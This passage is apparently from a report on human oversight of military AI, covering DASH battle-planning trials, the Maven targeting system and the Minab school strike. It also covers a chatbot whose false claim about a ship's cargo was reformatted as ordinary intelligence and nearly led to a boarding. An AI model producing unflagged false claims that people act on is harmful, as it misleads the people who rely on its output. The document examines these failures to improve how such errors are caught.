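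The UK's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. Its first part is a directive that the ministry's own organisations must follow, and each of them appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. It applies five ethical principles, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, with the means to do so built into the design. This goes further than the American requirement in one respect, because someone who understands an output should know when to doubt it, but "appropriately" is as hard to test as "readily" in the American text. The European Defence Agency's guidance on human factors binds a supplier only if a national ministry writes it into a contract.

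| Document | Is it binding? | What it asks of the interface or operator | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for US weapon programmes | Three interface requirements | Senior officials for some autonomous weapons, ordinary procurement officials for the rest |
| US operational testing manual | Yes, for most AI-enabled systems, but not generative AI | Usability, prediction and reaction to unexpected behaviour | Service test organisations, with a Pentagon director overseeing selected programmes |
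| US guidebooks | No | Advice on testing human systems integration and trust | The programme itself |
| JSP 936, part 1 | Yes, within the UK ministry | Appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs | Responsible officers inside the ministry |
| European Defence Agency guidance | No, unless a contract adopts it | Good practice in human factors | National ministries that adopt it |
| Proposal of Helmer and colleagues | No | Tests of the operator and machine as one system, repeated during its life | Nobody yet |

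Everyone with formal authority to check a system works for the organisation that wants it. Their findings can still be right, and the Pentagon's testers have published some very critical ones. But agreeing a pass mark before the trial would make it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

### The Army headset that had no pass mark

Microsoft developed the US Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, from its HoloLens goggles to give soldiers night vision, maps and other information in a single display. The Army did much of what human-centred design recommends. It tested prototypes with soldiers in a series of field trials, surveyed the soldiers and changed the design in response.

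The Department of Defense inspector general's 2022 *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* found that the Army had not defined a minimum level of user acceptance for the headset. The programme could therefore collect soldiers' opinions in every trial without having to conclude that they had rejected it. If 60 out of 100 soldiers said they would take the headset into combat, for instance, managers and critics could disagree about whether that was enough. With a threshold of 80 set beforehand, the same result would count as a rejection. The inspector general warned that buying the headset without users' acceptance could waste up to $21.88 billion.

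The Pentagon's testing office reported that, in an operational test later that year, most of the soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea or eyestrain. They also hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment.

The case offers little evidence about overseeing AI. The Army credited machine learning with helping to create the headset's training simulations, but the audit's main finding was about soldiers' acceptance of a display they wore, not of a machine whose judgements they had to check. An acceptance threshold would not have tested oversight, so an AI interface needs a separate threshold for the error interception rate, also set before the trial.

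### The 2026 UN conference

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference adopted no standard for human control and no requirements for interfaces.

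About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and any one country can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which it wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

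If the experts do write a rule on human control, it will raise the same problem as Directive 3000.09. A ban on unpredictable weapons, for example, would need to specify who must be able to predict what the weapon will do, under what conditions and how often they may be wrong. The mandate also concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so an instrument might not cover decision-support systems.

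## Designing and testing AI aids for air-mission planning

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week trials in which programmers built AI planning aids alongside the officers who would use them. These Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) let operators try prototypes while the software was still easy to change, as Hawley had wanted for Patriot. The Air Force has published impressive figures for the aids' speed and the number of plans they produce, and a few figures for the share of plans that would work. It does not appear to have published figures for how often operators recognised a bad plan.

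### One decision at a time

The users are air battle managers, who direct aircraft from command posts and radar planes. The Air Force team behind the trials divides their work into decision functions, using a scheme it calls the Transformational Model. It then asks developers for small programs that each handle one function. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes a trial that combined the three functions tested in 2025. If a crew discovered an enemy radar beside a planned flight route, the functions would work roughly like this:

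1. *Perceive actionable entity* recommends what the crew could do about the radar, such as jam it, destroy it or fly around it, within the rules of engagement.
2. *Match effectors* ranks the means available for each action. An effector is whatever produces the effect, for example a missile or a jamming aircraft.
3. *Generate battle courses of action* turns the best matches into full plans by adding routes, timing, refuelling and escorts.

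The operator would then compare several finished plans. One might destroy the radar soon but expose a bomber to other defences, while another might involve waiting for a jamming aircraft and using more fuel.

In *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) reported that DASH 2 developers first watched crews work without any aid, then designed and tested their tools in repeated rounds. This process is a compressed version of the ISO cycle. In DASH 1, the organisers did not prescribe a format or interface, and developers used operators' feedback to improve usability during the sprint.

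Two weeks is very little time to learn how experienced battle managers recognise that a plan will fail, though it is enough to find a confusing menu. A designer would need that knowledge to help battle managers catch the software's mistakes. The TADMUS researchers had studied 14 real incidents before they designed their display. The Air Force's accounts also give few details of what the operators saw. The screens in the published photographs are blurred for security, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence appeared beside each plan.

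### What the Air Force reported

**DASH 1** took place in April 2025 with American and Canadian battle managers, four companies and a team of military programmers. It covered the first function, deciding what actions are possible. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that crews ran a simulated combat scenario with their existing tools, then ran similar ones with the prototypes. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was "on par with human error". Crews always used the prototypes second, so practice may explain some of the gain, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. The TADMUS trial avoided this problem by varying the order.

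**DASH 2**, held in July 2025, focused on choosing weapons for identified targets. Six companies and a military team took part, and the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. The U.S. Department of War reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options, and was as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the department says that one change to its algorithm "would have raised" that share to more than 90%.

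Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters a less favourable account of the same trial. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of these subtle errors, a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

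The two accounts of DASH 2 are compatible, because software can match human accuracy and still produce many unworkable plans if people do too. The speed figures are harder to compare. By Claude's figures, the software is 120 times faster per batch of plans, or 400 times faster per plan. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes a figure of 16 times from Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director. Claude's figures cover only the time to generate plans, not the time a person needs to check them.

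The best-known result comes from **DASH 3** in September 2025, when operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven development teams on full courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48% were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

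Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and work with unclassified stand-ins for the data they knew. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

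The 97% figure is also the best score among several tools, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores or the number of plans it assessed. A tool's score can overstate its accuracy when it is chosen as the best of several. If seven tools were each right 90% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool scored 97% or better by luck would be about three in four.

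The DASH 3 result is not a reason to dismiss Claude's warning, which concerned DASH 2. The later tools may well have been better, but the simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A high score under those conditions does not show that developers had fixed mistakes such as sending infrared-guided weapons into cloud.

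**MASH**, a larger trial in May 2026, combined the three functions and had Space Force personnel work beside Air Force crews. Six companies and a military team supplied software. In EIN Presswire's copy of the Air Force release, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, one captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking the week before and could now complete five or six. The trial's lead scientist reported that the volume and quality of plans rose in the second week, but did not give the share that were workable. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying in July that "data analysis is ongoing".

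When the functions are joined, a mistake in one can pass into the next. If three programs were each right 90% of the time, with independent errors and no ability to correct earlier mistakes, only 73% of plans would be right throughout. An operator who saw only the finished plan would struggle to find where it went wrong.

The July 2026 DASH put a Space Force officer in charge of a joint crew. The AI tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data showed similar demands on Air Force and Space Force personnel.

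| Trial | Comparison | Speed | Number of options | Plans judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Crews without the aid, then with it | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Crews alone and crews with the aid | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 30 times as many (Claude: ten against three) | Accuracy equal to people's; 70% for one tool |
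| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans by people and plans by software | Under 1 minute against about 19 | No figure reported | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's account of the previous week | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure reported | No figure reported |
| DASH, July 2026 | None reported | No figure reported | No figure reported | No figure reported |

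### Whether operators caught the bad plans

Claude's answer to the unworkable plans was to keep a "human in the loop" to check them. The published results do not show how well that works. The DASH 3 figures, for example, compare plans written by people with plans written by software, but do not measure the effect of an operator's review.

More options make this review harder. Software that makes 30 times as many plans as people, with the same error rate, also makes 30 times as many bad ones. DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 solutions and three minutes per problem. An operator who looked at every solution would have had 0.6 seconds for each.

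In practice, nobody would read every recommendation. Ohlund said the tools ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent, so an operator could look at only the top few. The ranking is therefore part of the decision, because an operator who does this will miss a good plan in 40th place. Comparing the top few also does little to expose an error they share. If the software has ignored the clouds, all five plans on the screen may rely on infrared-guided weapons, in which case any plan the operator chooses will fail.

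Whether a person can spot such errors depends on how well she knows the problem. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued at a September 2025 conference that narrow uses of AI are safer at first because operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. But the trials have moved towards broader problems. Ohlund expects battle managers to prepare options involving space and cyber operations that they have no authority to order. An officer trained in air operations may not notice that the cyber part of a plan is unrealistic. The commander who receives the options may know more, but will have less time to check them.

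A few signs suggest that operators did look critically at the software's output. In DASH 3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, so she evidently saw that they needed work. She also said that this increased her trust in the system. In MASH, the operators' job was to test the software's logic and report its limitations to the developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to find faults, but people told to look for faults will probably find more than a tired crew in battle.

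None of the published accounts mentions deliberately inserted errors. Inserting them was hardly necessary in DASH 2, since one tool got 30% of its recommendations wrong. The organisers could have recorded which recommendations operators accepted, had experts judge the recommendations afterwards, and calculated the error interception rate and the share of good plans rejected. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, so it may already have some of the data needed.

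Independent judges would make the results more convincing. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force evaluated the DASH 3 plans. Henley's release does not explain the criteria, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The Air Force has published summaries and officials' remarks, but apparently not the full results of any sprint. These gaps matter more as the tools approach operational use. In a U.S. Air Force release, one of the team's officers said the framework was designed to move a capability to classified networks "once a capability is validated here". If validation covers only speed and the quality of the software's plans, a tool could reach those networks before anyone knows whether crews can catch its mistakes.

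### A slower process for fighter pilots

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) spent more of their effort on analysis before building anything. They are designing a display for a future fighter pilot who also commands several drones. An AI planner monitors the mission and proposes new plans when something goes wrong, a task that resembles the multi-drone experiments at the Army Research Laboratory. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, describe their process in four steps. (MUM-T stands for manned-unmanned teaming.)

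The researchers began by interviewing German Air Force pilots, holding workshops with them and observing mission-management courses. They learned that planning by hand is slow and produces fairly simple plans, and that crews can switch plans in flight only if they have prepared an alternative beforehand. They then carried out a work domain analysis with the pilots. This resembles a cognitive task analysis, but maps the purposes, functions and equipment that make up the work instead of what experts think while doing it.

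The next step was to list the human-factors questions the system raised. Some concerned the pilot, such as whether she would understand an AI-generated plan as well as one she had made herself. Others concerned the technology, such as how the planner should explain its results. A third group concerned the organisation, such as who has the authority to decide in each situation. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues want developers to decide, before development starts or as early in it as possible, how they will study these questions.

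In the third step, they turned the analysis into a mock-up that organises information in five levels (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026, *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*). The top level shows a plan's expected chance of success. The second shows its compliance with the mission's objectives and its risk, and the third breaks these down into items such as timing and danger to the drones. The pilot always sees these three levels as bars and icons, which are grey or white when all is well and turn yellow or red when something is wrong. She can click on an icon for lower-level details, such as the performance of a weapon.

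In the designers' example, the drones are about to attack an airfield when an anti-aircraft missile system appears near the runway. The icons for tasking and for risk to the drones turn red, and the planner offers two alternative plans. The pilot sees them beside the current plan, and the map shows which drone would attack which target under each. One plan might be more likely to destroy the targets but lose more drones. The designers want to leave this choice between priorities to the pilot.

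The display makes such a choice easy to see, but its colours, like the Army planning agent's explanations, depend on the information the planner has. If that information leaves out the missile system, the icons stay grey, and the pilot would need some other reason to check the map or open the details.

The fourth step, evaluation, has so far consisted of a workshop in which German Air Force pilots reviewed the mock-up. They liked the layout and understood the bars and icons, but found the risk display too detailed. They wanted more information on the map, and a diagram instead of a text schedule for the drones' tasks. They also wanted to set limits for the planner quickly, such as a new no-fly zone or an instruction to keep half the drones within a certain distance. To keep their workload down, they wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible.

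In earlier simulator tests, airline and drone pilots using displays based on the same design approach identified abnormal system states accurately. This result supports using coloured icons to draw attention to a known fault, but it does not show that fighter pilots would reject a bad plan whose icons were all grey.

The German process therefore provides a better justification for what is on the screen, while the American trials have had operators use working software and measured at least some of the results. Each could borrow from the other. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues plan to evaluate their revised design more formally in a high-fidelity flight simulator. They could include missions in which the map shows a missile site that the planner has missed, and count how many pilots refuse to send their drones past it.

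## Maven Smart System and AI-assisted targeting

The Air Force tested its planning aids in simulations, where a bad plan could harm no one. Meanwhile, the US military was adopting the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff find targets, choose weapons to use against them and send out orders. Maven supported thousands of strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. On the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a school in Minab. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later said that some staff had expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date intelligence.

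### From drone video to target lists

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to recognise vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, goes beyond drone video. It combines over 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. This lets an officer see an object from a satellite image together with radar data and intercepted signals.

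Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. If this means that 60% of its identifications are correct, 400 of every 1,000 would be wrong, and analysts who caught 90% of those errors would still miss 40. The figure alone does not show how many objects Maven fails to detect, or whether it is less accurate with camouflaged tanks than with tanks in the open.

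*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the spread of Maven Smart System. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the software in August 2020 and had made it central to its targeting by 2022. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command, the top level of US military headquarters, had licences by early 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

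*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early uses of Maven's AI in US targeting in Somalia. Harm to civilians rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

### Soldiers and engineers in the same exercises

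The corps' first experiment did not go especially well. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan said it showed "the art of the possible". The corps kept testing the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, where soldiers worked with software engineers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the approach to DevSecOps, a commercial practice in which one team writes, secures and runs a program and updates it often. For example, a targeting officer who could not tell how old an image was could report the problem to an engineer and might see a fix at the next exercise.

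This is close to what Hawley wanted for Patriot, and it lasted for years instead of the two weeks of an Air Force sprint. It shares a weakness with other design processes that depend on users' complaints. Officers will complain about a slow menu because they notice it every day, but they are much less likely to report that the screen hides a wrong classification, because they may never find out it was wrong.

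Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe an unusual feature of this kind of software. Users can build their own displays and rearrange the steps of their work. One headquarters might run its legal and intelligence reviews one after the other, while another runs them at the same time to save an hour. An officer can add the date of the latest image to her screen, or remove it to make room for something else. The people who know the work best can therefore improve the tool without waiting for a contractor. But testers can no longer assume that a result from one headquarters applies to another, or that an important warning is still on the screen a month after the test.

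The corps' best-known result is a saving in staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, referring to a 2024 analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, report that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sensors, communications and weapons all changed in the 19 years between the two headcounts, so Maven probably accounts for only part of the saving. The figures also concern Army targeting, which mostly uses artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say planning air strikes is significantly more complex, so the ratio may not hold for an air campaign like the one against Iran.

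A ratio of staff numbers also leaves out accuracy. A team of 20 might make fewer mistakes than a team of 2,000 because less information gets lost between people, but the smaller team also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. Suppose each person who reviews a wrong target has a 30% chance of spotting the error. If five people review it independently, at least one will spot the error 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). With two people, the figure is 51%.

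### How a detection becomes a target

When Maven detects an object such as a missile launcher in a satellite image, the detection can start a series of recommendations that ends with a proposal to attack. A simpler image-recognition program could draw a box around the launcher and leave the rest to an analyst.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describe the reviews that people carry out during the targeting process. The table combines these articles with accounts from Military Times, the Los Angeles Times and CSET. The order may vary, and the last column lists points on which these accounts give little or no detail.

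| Step | Software | People | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object | Flags possible objects in images. Fixed sites come from existing databases | Analysts interpret images and keep the databases up to date | Error rates for each kind of object |
| Nominate it as a target | Classifies it, and ranks it against other targets | Targeting staff judge whether striking it serves the operation's aims | The reasons that staff see for a ranking |
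| Plan the strike | Recommends a weapon and assembles a strike plan | Staff check the plan | Whether staff see alternatives |
| Review it | Drafts a legal justification | Lawyers and other reviewers examine it. Checking the underlying intelligence is optional | Whether reviewers see original images or only a summary, and how long they have |
| Approve it | Can format and send orders | A commander decides whether to strike | What is on the commander's screen, and whether she approves targets singly or in batches |

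Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, Anthropic's generative language model, to rank targets by strategic importance and draft the legal justifications. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But Albergotti reported that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites it had already identified. These accounts may describe different steps, since software that only ranks already identified targets could still seem to have "suggested" the ones at the top.

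The legal drafts could make a wrong classification harder to catch. If the record wrongly describes a building as a barracks, a language model can still write a competent case for attacking it. A lawyer who edits that draft may improve the argument without checking the evidence for the classification. A lawyer writing from scratch would have to look for that evidence, and might find that it was years old.

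Commanders approve strikes at the end of this process, but earlier steps limit what they can decide. A commander who sees only the top 50 targets cannot correct an error that ranked a better target 300th. She can still reject a wrong target among the 50 if the information she sees casts doubt on it.

### How long reviewers had

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of over 400 a day. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, 1,000 strikes in the first day works out to about 86 seconds per decision.

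The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one person reviews the targets one at a time, starting when the war starts. Staff had listed many fixed targets long before the war, and several people can work at once. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets equally and each worked 12 hours, each person would have 50 targets and about 14 minutes per target. If four of the 20 had to check each target, each check would have to take less than four minutes. The real number of reviewers and the time they spent do not appear to be public. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes with Maven, instead of hours.

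### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In March, UN and Iranian officials gave a total of at least 168. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The school also had a website.

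The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but news reports say a preliminary military review in early March found that it was probably responsible. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The account of events inside US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, is much less certain because it comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have come out since. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand it over.

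According to these officials, the main US intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The Decoder describes the database as a 1980s design that still relies heavily on manual entry, with a replacement that is years late. The site went into Maven with its old classification, along with other possible targets, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

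NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, when commercial pictures already showed the walls and play markings. The reported age may be approximate, the image may have been too coarse to show the changes, or the evidence may have been visible and nobody recognised it. A newer image would have solved the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

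The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have done everything its contract required while its users believed it did more.

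None of this establishes that Maven caused the strike or that an AI chose to attack a school, as The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also points out. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who keep the target lists for missing the changes in the imagery or failing to record public information about the school. That explains how the error got into the database, and the reported over-reliance on Maven would help explain why it stayed there until the strike.

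### Reviews that could have caught the error

The Decoder reports that people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Repeated reviews add little protection if everyone consults the same record. The five people in the earlier example had an 83% chance of catching an error between them because each looked at the target independently. If all five see only "Revolutionary Guard facility", the fifth has no more reason to object than the first.

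Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, might have broken this pattern. Vetting is optional, though a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

Software could also have compared old and new images of every fixed target automatically, without a reviewer first having to suspect a change. According to Albergotti's sources, people normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they send the target for closer analysis by computer vision. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab.

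Staff cuts made a further review less likely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and the number of staff across several of them fell by about 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because the military had decided not to involve them in planning. If 1,000 targets had needed such a review in the final week and the specialists had worked 12 hours a day, ten people would have had about 50 minutes for each target, and one person would have had five. Even a 50-minute review might have missed the school, but it would have been long enough to search the web for the site's name.

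Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Centcom has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes directly address the reported failure. But the share of anomalies the feature catches cannot be calculated without knowing how many it misses. Some staff wrongly believed in February that Maven would warn them if a record was out of date. The new feature gives staff more reason to believe this, so they may do less checking of their own.

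### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a different kind of failure, in which an AI chatbot itself produced the false information. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved commented. Most of the account is therefore unconfirmed. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, so there is no basis for linking the case to Maven.

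Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated as ordinary intelligence. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped write it, and called off the operation.

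People caught this error late, and how they found it is still unclear. If a routine check before every boarding exposed it, the system worked, although with little time to spare. If one officer happened to question the report, the next false one might get through. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said which checks the report passed before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced a mistake. What the cargo really was is also unknown.

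The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer is recognisable as such on a screen, but once it was in the standard format, readers had no obvious sign that the central claim had come from software rather than a person who had read the manifest. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, made a related point in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on doubts about their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

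CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Opportunities for such mistakes are growing quickly. The Pentagon says that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, its general AI service, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 put a false claim into a report that someone acted on, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such reports.

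### What a better interface could have done

The two cases suggest several changes to what reviewers see. The table lists each change with the data, staff or decisions it would have needed. The changes are inferences from the reported failures, and no one has tested whether they would have prevented either event.

| Check | What the interface could do | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the classification of the Minab site still valid? | Show when someone last verified it, and from what evidence | A database that stores those dates accurately |
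| Has anyone questioned it? | Show the 2019 note beside the target | A connection between the two intelligence systems |
| Has the site changed? | Place old and new images side by side for every fixed target | Recent images, and analysts to look at them |
| What has Maven not checked? | List missing checks, such as "current use of building not verified" | Training that gives staff the same understanding of the software |
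| Are there civilians nearby? | Send the target to a specialist and withhold approval until she replies | Enough specialists, and commanders who are willing to wait |
| Who concluded that the ship carried nuclear parts? | Mark the claim as a chatbot's and link it to the manifest | A rule that the mark stays when staff copy or reformat the report |
| Does other intelligence support the claim? | Show that the report relies on one analysis | Someone with the authority to delay the boarding |

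Showing the dates of target data would be easy and might have helped at Minab. However, old data seem to be common. The Decoder reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. If Maven had put an age warning on most of its 1,000 targets, staff would soon have learned to ignore it. A warning that appeared only when new images or public records conflicted with the database would be more useful, but it would need more of the infrastructure that was missing in February.

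The changes that withhold approval are harder for a commander to ignore than a label, but also harder to accept. The White House had demanded an overwhelming attack, and planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Under that pressure, a commander might have told her staff to switch off any control that delayed the first day's target list. Users of this kind of software may be able to do that by redesigning their own workflow.

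### What approval demonstrates

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," while AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Six months later, witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing at the House of Representatives, warned that a person's approval may not ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

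Both statements can be true, because Cooper described who makes the final decision, while the witnesses were concerned with whether making it gives that person control. If a commander approved the Minab target knowing only that the database listed it as a naval facility, she made the final decision but had little control over whether the missiles hit a school, because nothing she saw would have shown that one was there. Policy does not resolve this question either, since Directive 3000.09's interface requirements may not cover a system like Maven.

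A stronger version of the argument in Cooper's post is that commanders answer for their decisions, so they have a reason to demand good evidence and refuse targets that look weak. The ship case partly supports this, because officials looked again before sending people aboard. Keating cites a less encouraging example from Israel, where the magazine *+972* reported that personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Commanders were accountable there too, but this did not make people check the system's output.

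Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses at the hearing, raised a broader objection, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, better reviews of individual targets would not settle whether it was worth striking so many. The War on the Rocks essay is more optimistic about the technology, but argues that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at this speed and should redesign it, for example by having a second AI system challenge each recommendation. The essay also warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. At Minab, public evidence of the error was available for a second system to find, but such a system would be less useful against an error that no available source contradicts.

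CSET's recommendations concern how to spread this kind of software beyond targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two other uses, keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition and planning daily air sorties, and concluded that access to data was a greater obstacle than writing the software. They make three recommendations:

1. *Make the necessary data available digitally.* Much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that belong to individual units.
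2. *Copy the best practices of the XVIII Airborne Corps and others,* including having operators and engineers develop software together. The Pentagon's AI office should collect these lessons and fund teams to help combatant commands with data and evaluation.
3. *Use the new tools in command centres during real operations,* so that staff gain experience and engineers get feedback.

The first recommendation is the most relevant to Minab, though the 2019 note was already digital and still reached nobody who needed it. The data also have to be connected, and someone has to correct the old record. The third recommendation is riskier, because real operations show engineers what is slow or confusing but are a poor way to learn about wrong targets. If a strike destroys an empty warehouse that the database called a barracks, the staff who approved it may never hear about the mistake and so count the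 strike as a success.

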